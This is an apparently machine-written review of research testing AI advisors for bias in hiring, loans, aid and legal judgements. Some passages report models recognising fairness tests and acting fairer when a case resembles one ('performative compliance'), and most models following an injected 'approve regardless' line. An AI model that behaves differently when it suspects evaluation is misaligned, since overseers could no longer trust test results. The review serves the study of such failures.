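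In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises the deeper objection that race has no isolated effect, because it isn't a surface trait like freckles. She regards it as a system of social meanings, created by slavery, segregation and other practices, that changes what other facts mean. Her title refers to a television sketch that seems to isolate the effect of race, in which Murphy puts on white make-up and a shop worker lets him have a newspaper for free.

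Suppose a black applicant and a white applicant list the same high school diploma. An employer may value the black applicant's diploma less, because segregation and neglect left many black neighbourhoods with worse schools. The tester could give that applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but this would invite other assumptions. Sex raises the same difficulty. If a man and a woman with the same résumé apply for a job in identical skirts, nobody would think they differ only in sex.

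Kohler-Hausmann wants to keep such tests, which she calls important and valuable. She thinks they reveal discrimination because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment. That is a moral judgement informed by history, and an experiment can't establish it by measuring race alone.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) surveys several replies from defenders of causal tests. Greiner and Rubin propose that testers change the decision-maker's perception of race, which is possible even if nobody can change a person's race. Sen and Wasow divide race into components and ask whether any of them causes worse treatment. Weinberger looks at the effects of signals of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge the reply about perception, particularly the common assumption that an effect of perceived race is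 the same thing as discrimination.

Mossé and colleagues offer a different reply, using the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, perhaps from crimson to cyan. We can still say that the redness caused the pecking, because any shade of red would have had the same effect. On their account, race can be a cause in the same way, even though changing it means changing some of the features that make it up. But this works only if different ways of making the change have much the same effect, and someone still has to state which features belong to race.

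Testers can roughly check the condition about similar effects. If different names, different pronouns and membership of a women's football club all change the advice by a similar amount, the advisor is probably responding to the applicant's sex. If only one name has an effect, the cause may be something specific to that name. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* uses two names for each group.

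Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that swapping a description tests only whether the advice stays the same when those words change, not what would have happened to a person of another race. A lender can also settle for this more modest conclusion, because if changing a name changes the advice on a loan, the lender has a problem to fix whichever philosophical account is right.

The objection matters least for facts that don't change what the rest of the file means. If the employee adds that his mother cried whenever he left for work, that doesn't change the meaning of his attendance log. Nor does a more moving description of the loan applicant's eviction change the meaning of the rest of the application, provided both letters report the same events. Parenthood is harder to isolate because it changes how a reader understands a career gap, and a reader may understand a father's gap differently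 from a mother's. Race and sex are the hardest to isolate because they can affect the meaning of almost anything on a résumé.

### When the test itself misleads

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied how much a test's result depends on its design. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most requests concerned jobs, loans and emergency care, and the main comparisons used names to signal race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications at once.

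None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for making so many comparisons. Without the correction, 36 comparisons would produce about two significant differences by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, even if the models treated everyone alike. For example, the models rated job applications under Black names 0.047 points higher than the same applications under white names, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. A tester who had made only that comparison would have reported an advantage for Black applicants.

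In a follow-up analysis, Vohra and Ravikiran also tested which differences they could rule out, using equivalence margins set in advance and based on the gaps reported in *FairFund-Bench*. In hiring, they could rule out gaps of that size in both ratings and rankings. For loan and emergency cases, the rankings were too imprecise to detect or rule out such a gap.

The researchers planted gaps of known size in some of the rankings to check that their method could find bias. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A lender can check its own test by secretly instructing a copy of its advisor to favour hardship letters slightly. If the test doesn't detect this bias, then finding none in the real advisor is weak evidence that the advisor is unbiased.

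One of the researchers' checks almost misled them because the applications with Black names happened to be weaker. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for the others. When the researchers reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when they compared the effect of the rewording on the same applications. Testers who run only part of their files, or lose some answers to errors, should check that every remaining file still appears in both versions.

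The models also recognised the most obvious tests. In some requests, the same application appeared four times under names suggesting different races. The researchers later showed each model its request in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models always picked a test of fairness or bias when choosing from a list, and described it that way 89 per cent of the time when answering in their own words.

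In the rankings, the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. They did the same when four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so ties between otherwise identical texts are no evidence of how a model treats race. A model that detects a test may also behave better than usual.

How often models recognise a test depends on how researchers ask. When models chose from a list of possible purposes, they picked a fairness test for 74 per cent of the sets that contained no contrast between groups, but they described only 5 per cent of those sets that way in their own words. When they saw applications one at a time, they never described them as a fairness test in their own words, although some often chose that purpose from the list. A tester should therefore put each version in a separate session, so that the model never sees both.

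Separate sessions won't help if the file draws attention to the fact. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, one of them better for a particular person. The prompts either left out that person's identity, stated it in a label such as "woman, Hispanic", or included a logic puzzle from which the model had to work out the same identity.

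Models first chose between two options without any information about the person's identity. In cases where they had chosen the better option for the person, adding a label that stated the identity made them switch to the worse one about 10 per cent of the time. When they had to work out the identity from the hardest puzzles, they switched about 15 per cent of the time, a rise of 4.4 points across 13 models. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models solved nearly all the puzzles, so mistakes about identity don't explain the difference.

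Shafiei and colleagues call this *performative compliance*, meaning that a model acts fairly when a case resembles a fairness test and less fairly when it doesn't. They measure it with a *cue visibility gap*. For each group, they subtract the rate of harmful switches from the rate of helpful ones, then subtract the puzzle result from the label result. For women, the average fell from +2.8 points with labels to −0.9 with puzzles, a gap of 3.7.

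The evidence for performative compliance is weaker than it looks from these figures. Harmful switches also became more common for men and for white people, so hiding the labels seems to have made the models harsher in general. The extra work of solving the puzzles could also explain the gap. In a control that separated this effect from that of hiding the label, the extra work accounted for most of the gap in the smaller open models, while whether the label was visible mattered more in the leading ones. The leading models mostly had smaller gaps to begin with, and a few models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction.

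The study still gives a good reason to test facts the way real applicants reveal them. Candidates are more likely to mention a nursery, or explain that they can start once the school term begins, than to write "parental status: mother of two" at the top of a letter. The comparison letter should contain a hint that is just as hard to interpret, or the tester may mistake the effect of a harder text for the effect of parenthood.

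### A test for the job candidate's file

The employer that wants the advisor to ignore parenthood could start with the candidate's original letter about her career gap and change one fact at a time. These comparisons would cover the main risks.

| Changed version | Compare with | The advice should |
|---|---|---|
| The gap has another explanation, such as time abroad | the original letter | stay the same |
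| She mentions collecting someone from nursery at five | she mentions choir practice at five | stay the same |
| A father wrote the letter | the original letter | stay the same |
| She has no gap and never mentions children | the original letter | change only as much as the extra experience justifies |
| She didn't take the bookkeeping course | the original letter | become less favourable |

No explanation for a career gap is perfectly neutral, since time abroad may impress one reader and worry another. The employer should therefore try several explanations and check whether the advisor treats a gap for raising children differently from all the others. It should also choose its main comparison before seeing any results.

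The employer needs to test many different résumés rather than run one candidate's letter repeatedly. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that using only 12 basic applications in each field limits how far their results generalise. If the advisor will rank candidates in real use, the employer should place each version among ordinary applications of varying quality. The employer should also rotate its place in the list, because in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about 0.11 positions.

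## What tests show about sympathy and hardship

In tests so far, sympathy has had little effect on language models' decisions when a law or a written rule settles the case. Hardship has mattered much more when models had to divide money among people in need without instructions on what should count. The evidence comes from court cases, decisions under explicit rules such as a minimum credit score, and requests for aid.

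### Judges and models on the same case

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether legally irrelevant facts about a defendant influence judges. They gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal in a war crimes case, adapted from a real one at an international tribunal. The briefs focused on a single, easily understood point of law. The researchers separately varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) supported the lower court's decision.

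The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, but they upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Their written reasons never mentioned what the defendant was like. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

Only 15 or 16 judges read about each defendant, so the 45-point gap amounts to about seven decisions. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be from about 15 to 75 points. Researchers later gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again estimated that precedent mattered less than the defendant's irrelevant characteristics.

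In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), 91 students from elite US law schools decided the same war crimes appeal and, unlike the judges, followed the precedent instead of their sympathies. Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025), and the model also followed the precedent rather than sympathy. They tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

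Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case in which a driver injures a friend in an accident while giving them a lift. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied the location of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a *standard*, which leaves more to judgement. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time.

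But when Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave that case to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, they found no evidence that sympathy affected the human judges' decisions either, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | war crimes | none detected | large |
| 91 law students | war crimes | strong | none detected |
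| GPT-4o | war crimes | strong | none detected |
| 61 federal judges | car accident | weak evidence at best | none detected |
| GPT-5 | car accident | decided every answer | none |

How far sympathy affects judges seems to depend on the case, so it would be wrong to conclude that judges generally follow their sympathies while models follow the law. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), judges were more likely to cancel a credit-card debt if the borrower had spent the money caring for a sick relative than if they had spent it on a spring-break trip. The debt case is closer to the loan applicant's letter than a war crimes appeal is, but neither of the two experiments on models included it.

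Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, whom most people would consider unqualified to judge, and they don't conclude that it was the better judge. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner developed the argument. Models learn from published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of a decision. They have no access to the motives, experience and institutional pressures behind it. On this view, a judge who departs from precedent for a sympathetic defendant may have noticed that the law would produce a bad result. Counting every departure as an error would hide this, particularly when the law is a standard that gives judges some discretion.

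The argument would be stronger if the judges in the war crimes case had given sympathy as a reason. Nussbaum's merciful judge examines a person's life to justify a milder penalty, but these judges wrote only about law and policy, so neither side could have challenged the consideration that apparently made the difference. Posner himself wants humans to decide close cases partly "so we can argue about it". An advisor also lacks a judge's authority to show mercy, so GPT-4o's behaviour is a better model for an advisor than the judges' behaviour, provided that the advisor reports the sympathetic facts separately.

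Models may still rate people more highly for having suffered. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for the *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. In one story, a student named Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the iPad, even though her own actions were the same. The difference was 0.5 points in the human experiment Liu used for comparison.

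Liu also looked for *halo effects*, in which one impressive trait influences judgements about something else:

- *Company.* When a company had discriminated against its employees, models awarded them 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation if the company was prestigious. The human figure was about 3 times.
- *University.* An expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. This changed the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 for people.
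- *Occupation.* DeepSeek V3.1 gave an embezzling doctor about a year more in prison than an embezzling receptionist. The other three models that answered gave sentences that differed by about three months at most.

An employer can learn fairly little from these results. Liu used one story for each effect and averaged about ten answers per model, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers to several of the questions. A higher rating for Lucia's character might not change a decision about her, such as whether she gets a loan. The models may also have assumed that a prestigious company pays higher salaries, which could justify higher compensation. Another apparent success is due to the limits of the rating scale. People give an assault victim less moral credit if she had first consented to some intimacy, and the models showed no such penalty, but only two models answered both versions, and both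 gave the maximum rating each time, so no difference could have appeared.

### Hardship stories under explicit rules

Chun and Elkins ran a much larger test. Their nine main cases concern loans, emergency triage and appeals against university grades. An explicit rule settles each case, such as the rule that a patient whose blood oxygen is below 92 per cent must get priority. Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3-8B, decided every case both with a hardship story and with a neutral passage. In one of the most emotional stories, the writer pleads for compassion and describes days when they could not get out of bed.

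The stories made almost no difference. Overall drift was −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4, well inside the researchers' 3-point margin. The decision changed in 194 of 6,734 pairs, or 2.9 per cent, and slightly more of those changes hurt the applicant than helped. The most harrowing stories had no more effect than the mildest.

This is good evidence that a sad story rarely makes these models break a clear rule. In a separate test, Chun and Elkins read the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. Each time the model was given a hardship story, it mentioned the story in its reasoning and rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. Raz's standard permits this, but a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its decision.

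The main test provides weaker evidence about difficult cases. The favourable decision was correct in three of the nine cases, and the models made it about a third of the time, so most of the cases were probably clear-cut. The prompts also told the models to ignore inadmissible information, and the rules stated that hardship stories were inadmissible. The researchers removed these aids in further tests. They also tried less clear-cut cases, stories that another model had written to be as persuasive as possible, and five immigration cases.

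| Test | Drift in points | 95% interval | Whole interval within 3 points of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 | yes |
| No instruction about the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 | no |
| No rule against hardship stories, and the story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 | no |
| Three less clear-cut cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 | no |
| Stories written to persuade | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 | no |
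| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 | yes |

The +2.4 estimate is within the margin, as Chun and Elkins say, but its interval extends to nearly twice the margin, so it is unclear whether the stories had a real effect. This uncertainty matters because this version of the test is the closest to ordinary use. Managers who paste in a whole file rarely put the sad parts in a separate section labeled inadmissible.

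The estimated effect was much larger in one of the less clear-cut cases, where a student has completed 40 per cent of an assignment and the appeal depends on whether this counts as "substantial progress". The story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. The rise came from two models, Llama-3-8B (50 points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (36.8 points), so the other six must have become slightly stricter on average.

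Each model answered only about 20 times per version, and Chun and Elkins reasonably warn that the largest of many results may be a fluke. But a university would use only one model, and if it chose Llama-3-8B or Grok 4.1 Fast, the overall figure of 8.2 for the eight models would badly understate the problem.

The other two less clear-cut cases add little evidence. The loan applicant barely met every numerical requirement, but that was enough to qualify, so the models approved the loan every time. For the borderline patient, the story had almost no effect on average, but the interval extended more than 10 points in each direction.

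In the immigration cases, six of the eight models showed no drift. Nearly all of the small average effect came from Llama-3-8B, which favoured applicants with hardship stories by 6.1 points. The most distressing stories, about torture and persecution, appeared in a case about missing the one-year deadline for claiming asylum, and no model changed its advice in that case. Chun and Elkins count this as a success, since the deadline was the only rule in the test. But US law excuses some late claims in extraordinary circumstances, which can include the effects of past persecution, so an advisor that ignored such a story in a real case could be ignoring a legally relevant fact.

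The test with persuasive stories has a more serious problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 27 stories, three for each case, and the average drift was only +0.6 points. But the decision changed in 43 per cent of pairs, about fifteen times the rate in the main test, and Chun and Elkins don't explain why. There are at least two possibilities:

- *The stories worked.* The researchers checked that each story pushed against the correct decision. Some would therefore have pushed towards approval and others towards refusal, and successes in both directions would leave the drift near zero.
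- *The answers were paired wrongly.* Suppose a model approves a third of all cases. If the analysis compared each answer with an answer to some unrelated case, the two would differ with a probability of 2 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 44 per cent.

The first possibility would mean that persuasive stories are very effective, and the second that the flip rate is meaningless. A table of decisions for each case would show which is right. Until one is available, this test is no reason to think that models can resist a carefully written letter, perhaps one written with another model's help.

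A direct instruction had a large effect. When the researchers began the prompt with a line telling the models to approve regardless, approvals rose from 34 to 85 per cent, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted. An applicant can't normally write in that part of the prompt, but the result shows that most of these models weren't applying the rules rigidly whatever else they read.

Chun and Elkins also claim that models are about a hundred times less susceptible than people. They compare a Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two rates, of 0.003 for models with 0.3 to 0.8 for people. If a third of applicants were normally approved, an *h* of 0.3 would mean a rise of about 15 percentage points, and 0.8 a rise of about 39.

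The human figures come from experiments on other questions. Some tested whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost, and others were the juror studies that Steblay and colleagues combined. None of the participants read a hardship letter from someone with a credit score of 672 when the minimum was 680, and loan officers might also refuse that applicant almost every time. Who is tested also matters. Holste and Spamann (2025) report in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that in most experiments, lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that their comparison is indirect and call for a study of people on the same cases.

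Their results also raise some concern about how models treat facts that should count. When the researchers changed a decisive fact in the loan and triage cases, the models almost always gave the new correct answer. In two of the grade appeals, where the change concerned the student's documentation, the models did so only about half the time. DiSorbo and colleagues found that models were similarly rigid in refusing exceptions that most people would grant. A university pleased that its advisor ignores pleading letters could fail to notice that it also mishandles valid evidence.

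### Dividing money among people in need

*FairFund-Bench* tested what models do without explicit rules. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models had to allocate the money by "funding priority", a term the prompt didn't define.

In one request, a tenant without a working car has had to give up most of their shifts and is two months behind on rent. The versions differ in how the tenant lost the car:

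- There was an accident.
- The tenant put off getting engine trouble checked, and the car broke down.
- The tenant crashed after drinking.
- The tenant crashed after drinking and has since started counselling.

A fifth version gives no cause. The rent arrears and the risk of eviction are the same in all five.

The table shows how much more the models gave to one kind of request than to another. The last column gives each gap as a share of what each person would have received in an equal split, because that amount was $2,000 when cause varied, $2,500 when race varied and $5,000 when gender varied.

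| Comparison | Average gap | Share of an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cause over the person's own choice | $469 | 23% |
| Own choice over a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | $691 | 35% |
| Stigmatised cause with recovery over the same cause without it | $795 | 40% |
| Between white and other applicants, in either direction | $121 | 5% |
| Between women and men, in either direction | $102 | 2% |

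The figure for recovery depends heavily on Grok 4.20, which gave $3,508 more to people who had taken steps to recover. The average for the other 13 models is about $590.

The race and gender figures come from sets of requests that also described different situations. When only the names differed, most models gave everyone the same amount, and the average gaps fell to $36 and $25. But they rarely split the money equally when only the cause differed. They may have learned in training to recognise comparisons of race and gender, but not of blame, as tests of fairness.

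The difference between the effects of cause and race is smaller when both are tested in the same format. The large figures for cause come from sets in which the five requests were otherwise identical. In a smaller sample where the situations also varied, the typical model gave $165 more when the hardship had an outside cause than when it resulted from the person's own choice. That is 8 per cent of an equal share, compared with 5 per cent for race.

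Naming a criterion made the gap larger. *FairFund-Bench* tried this on the same smaller sample and reports the median across models.

| Instruction | Outside cause over own choice | Recovery over no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Funding priority only | $165 | $100 |
| Who would benefit most | $280 | $433 |
| Who is most deserving | $381 | $467 |

Unsurprisingly, asking who deserves help increased the penalty for blame. The middle row is more worrying, because the benchmark's wording there was meant to express need, and the tenant needs the rent just as much whoever caused the crash. But a model asked who would benefit most may reasonably predict that money will help less if the person is still drinking. An organisation that wants to ignore blame should therefore explicitly tell the model to do so and test whether the instruction works.

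### Whether models should copy human ideas of desert

The models' preferences fit a well-known account of how people judge claims to welfare. *FairFund-Bench* takes it from the work of Wim van Oorschot and Femke Roosma, who draw on surveys in several Western countries. They identify five criteria, whose initials spell CARIN:

- *Control*, whether the person is to blame for being in need
- *Attitude*, whether they seem grateful
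- *Reciprocity*, what they have contributed to others
- *Identity*, whether they belong to the same group as the person judging
- *Need*, how badly off they are

The versions of the tenant's story differ in how much control the tenant had over the hardship, and the names vary the tenant's identity. Every request ends with similar thanks, so the tenant's attitude stays the same. Across the 14 models, the strongest tended to follow the expected pattern most closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest. The pattern therefore can't be expected to disappear just because models become more capable.

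Giving weight to how much control people had over their hardship is defensible. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 that justice should make up for disadvantages people didn't choose, which implies that choices matter. The people who pay for a fund may want it to favour those who couldn't have avoided their trouble. The cause of the hardship may also help predict what will happen next. For example, a month's rent may be more likely to keep the tenant housed if they have started counselling.

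However, the two tenants face the same eviction, and the model knows almost nothing about how one of them came to drink. Letting a single sentence about drinking decide who gets help also rewards applicants who hide such facts. The benchmark's score for following human judgements rises when a model penalises stigmatised causes, but *FairFund-Bench* explicitly does not treat a high score as fair and expresses strong concern about the penalty. It also has no human judgements of these particular requests to compare with the models', so nobody knows whether people would have been harsher or kinder.

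Organisations may reasonably disagree about how much blame should count, but an advisor shouldn't decide for them without saying so. A hardship fund that pays according to need should have its advisor ignore the cause of the hardship, except where the cause shows what help is required. A fund that rewards efforts to recover should publish that criterion, so that applicants know to mention counselling. In the benchmark, the models returned only numbers, so a manager given this advice could not have seen how much of the difference came from blame.

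### Why the results differ, and how to find out

The most natural explanation is that models use written criteria when they have them and otherwise use common ideas about who deserves help. Hardship stories had almost no effect on decisions about loans with a minimum credit score, and may have affected a grade appeal that depended on "substantial progress". The cause of someone's hardship clearly affected decisions about aid when the prompt gave no criteria.

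But the studies also differed in what they changed. Chun and Elkins added emotion and tried to leave every relevant fact alone, while *FairFund-Bench* changed a fact about blame and kept the tone fairly even. Perhaps, in every setting, models ignore emotional language and respond to facts about blame. Lucia's story fits this second explanation, because its tone is flat and a single fact raised her rating. GPT-5's answers about the car accident fit the first explanation less well, since sympathy had no effect even when the law was a standard instead of a rule.

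The form of the answer may also matter, since a small preference can change how a model divides $10,000 without turning a refusal into an approval. Comparing people side by side probably isn't the whole cause, because the models also favoured less blameworthy applicants when they rated requests one at a time.

A lender could separate the two main explanations by testing the AI advisor on the same loan files under two instructions, one with a minimum credit score and one calling only for an overall judgement of whether to lend. Under each instruction, the lender would compare the advisor's responses to a plain letter about an eviction and a more moving letter about the same events. It would also compare responses to an eviction that followed a landlord's bankruptcy and one that followed the applicant's gambling, keeping the finances identical.

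If the effect depends on written criteria, neither change should have much effect under the minimum score, and at least one should have an effect under the open instruction. A drift clearly larger than the margin under the minimum score would refute that explanation, and so would a negligible drift under both instructions. If models respond to blame but not to emotion, gambling should count against the applicant under both instructions, and the more moving letter should have no effect under either. The gambling result would need careful interpretation, because a lender might accept gambling as evidence about repayment under the open instruction but should disregard it under the minimum score.

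## What tests show about parenthood, identity and background

Researchers have often tested language models for racial and gender bias but have rarely tested how models treat parents. We therefore know less about how an AI advisor would treat a job candidate who stayed at home with small children than about one whose name suggests a particular race.

### Pregnancy, parenthood and career gaps

In the most direct test, *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) took 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction and gave each one names suggesting different races and genders. They added a sentence to some versions saying that the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity leave, caring for two children until they were old enough for nursery school, that she was pregnant, or that the applicant volunteered for the Democratic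 or Republican Party. They then asked the models whether each résumé suited a particular job category.

Names made no detectable difference to GPT-3.5, Bard or Claude. But Claude accepted suitable résumés significantly less often when they mentioned pregnancy or maternity leave. Claude also favoured Democrats, and GPT-3.5 favoured them by 30 percentage points for teaching jobs. Bard was the most consistent of the three. The table shows how much each fact changed the share of suitable résumés that a later model, Claude 2, accepted.

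| What differed | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.9 points | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Gender | 4.5 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Maternity leave | 17.1 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Pregnancy | 25.8 | 24.5 | 11.4 |

The race and gender differences could be due to chance, as could the difference for maternity leave in construction. The pregnancy differences are too large to be due to chance, and they are clearly mistakes, because being pregnant does not change whether a résumé is a teacher's.

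The result for maternity leave is harder to interpret because the added sentence revealed both a two-year gap and two children. The model may have reacted to either, or to finding personal information on a résumé at all. When the researchers examined Alpaca, a small open model, one reason it produced for rejecting a candidate was that mentioning maternity leave "could be seen as a liability".

The bias nearly disappeared when the models judged summaries of the résumés, even for Claude, whose summaries mentioned the pregnancy at least 80 per cent of the time. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that a summary makes it easier for a model to focus on the relevant facts. This somewhat supports giving an advisor an extract instead of the whole file, though these models are now more than three years old.

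Very little later work repeats the test on newer models. The closest is *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), which tested what models would ask candidates rather than whom they would hire. Eighteen models each chose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, 50 of which were unlawful under US federal employment law. When the prompt described only the job, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6 per cent of any model's choices. The researchers then added a memo, for example from a manager or an insurer, that called for personal information about candidates.

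With such a memo, the models chose "What are your childcare arrangements?" in 12.9 per cent of trials. Picking 25 of the 200 questions at random would include it 12.5 per cent of the time, so on average the models were no longer avoiding it. They chose "How many children do you have?" in only 4.9 per cent of trials, perhaps because it sounds less practical than a question about childcare.

When a memo cited company policy, unlawful questions rose from none to 63 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, while Claude Opus 4.7 still chose almost none. Among human resources professionals, the share rose from 1.2 to 11.6 per cent. A detailed reminder of the law brought it back down to 1.9 per cent, and lowered it for most of the models too. Lawyers who checked the questions labelled unlawful agreed with the label 87 per cent of the time, and some thought that a question might only be evidence of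 an intent to discriminate, rather than unlawful in itself. The study does not show that a model would hold a candidate's answer against her.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models, in 12 languages, whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as those without one. All ten tended to agree, with average answers ranging from +0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to +1.78 for GPT-5.2 on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers know of no published study that has established whether this is true. An advisor that assumes a gap makes no difference may therefore have no better grounds than one that assumes it shows low commitment. A model that agrees with the general claim might also still rank a particular candidate lower for having a gap.

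Real employers do seem to penalise such gaps. Njoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Discrimination Against Women and Parents in Semi‐Automated Hiring Systems*, sent invented CVs to 211 US job advertisements. Fathers who had taken extended parental leave did worst, followed by mothers who had done the same. The study can't separate the software's contribution from the recruiters'. Comparing only mothers and fathers who took leave would suggest that mothers had an advantage, so anyone testing an advisor also needs to compare each group with parents who took no leave.

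There is even less evidence on marital status. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found that text generated in South Asian languages tended to praise marriage and stigmatise single people, especially women, but showed no consistent pattern for the number of children. The text included things like to-do lists, but no advice about a person.

The effect of parenthood on AI loan and pay advice seems to be almost untested. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method that could test it. A model writes two versions of a loan application, one with a chosen concept clearly present and one without it, with as few edits as possible between them. A lender could choose parenthood as the concept. Comparing only men with women wouldn't be enough, as the hiring figures in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* showed.

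### Race, sex and disability in hiring

There is far more evidence on race and sex, and most recent hiring studies find small advantages for Black and female candidates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in a name suggesting race. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. On sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or sex. Only one of the models dates from 2023, so the change over time is less certain than these figures suggest.

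Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, estimated how much each fact about a candidate affected the choices of 29 models. They built profiles for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, and varied the candidates' qualifications and their stated sex, race and disability. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones. On average they selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than non-disabled ones, although some models selected them more often. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education.

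The researchers also compared ten of these models with earlier versions that had learned only to predict text. The later versions had also gone through *alignment training*, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human norms. The percentages below are calculated from the reported estimates for those ten pairs.

| Comparison | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
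| Women and men | women selected 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black and white candidates | Black candidates selected 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled and other candidates | disabled candidates selected 3% less often | 8% less often |

All three gaps grew with alignment training, but so did the models' response to qualifications, which had been very weak in the earlier versions. Training multiplied the weight of each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Women's advantage grew somewhat more, about fivefold, while the disability penalty grew only about two and a half times. Relative to the weight of a qualification, the disability penalty therefore shrank by at least a quarter.

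Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates fare worse because the training material contains less about them. In the safety examples used to train one open model, Olmo 3, content supporting equal standing for disabled people was 34 per cent less common than similar content about gender and 40 per cent less common than similar content about race. The explanation is plausible, but a firmer test would be to add more such examples, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

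They also found that when a profile gave no work experience, alignment-trained models marked down all three groups more than other candidates. An employer that removes employment dates to hide career gaps should therefore still tell the advisor how much experience each person has.

David Rozado has reached similar results on gender. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), published in *PeerJ Computer Science*, he gave each of 22 models a job description and had it choose between two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. All 22 favoured the female names across 70 professions, as Guey and colleagues report. He also wrote *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, the January 2026 report that found a slight preference for women in other decisions too. Its publisher, the Manhattan Institute, is a conservative think tank, but Gao and colleagues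 and Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, found the same preference in hiring with different methods.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) designed *AgentFairBench* to test agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions, but each decision came from a single request. Some prompts asked the model to reason first, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it needed more information, but it never received any more or carried out an action. This makes the study quite a good test of AI advisors, which only make recommendations, though a poor test of agents.

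Four models made 7,909 decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each file appeared under names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. After statistical correction, consistent differences remained only in hiring, where names suggesting white men received the lowest scores. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 of the usual variation between runs, so if a candidate's score typically varied by 5 points out of 100 from run to run, the names would move it by about 0.8 to 1.6 points. Morla and colleagues decline to generalise from this, partly because three of the four models came from one company.

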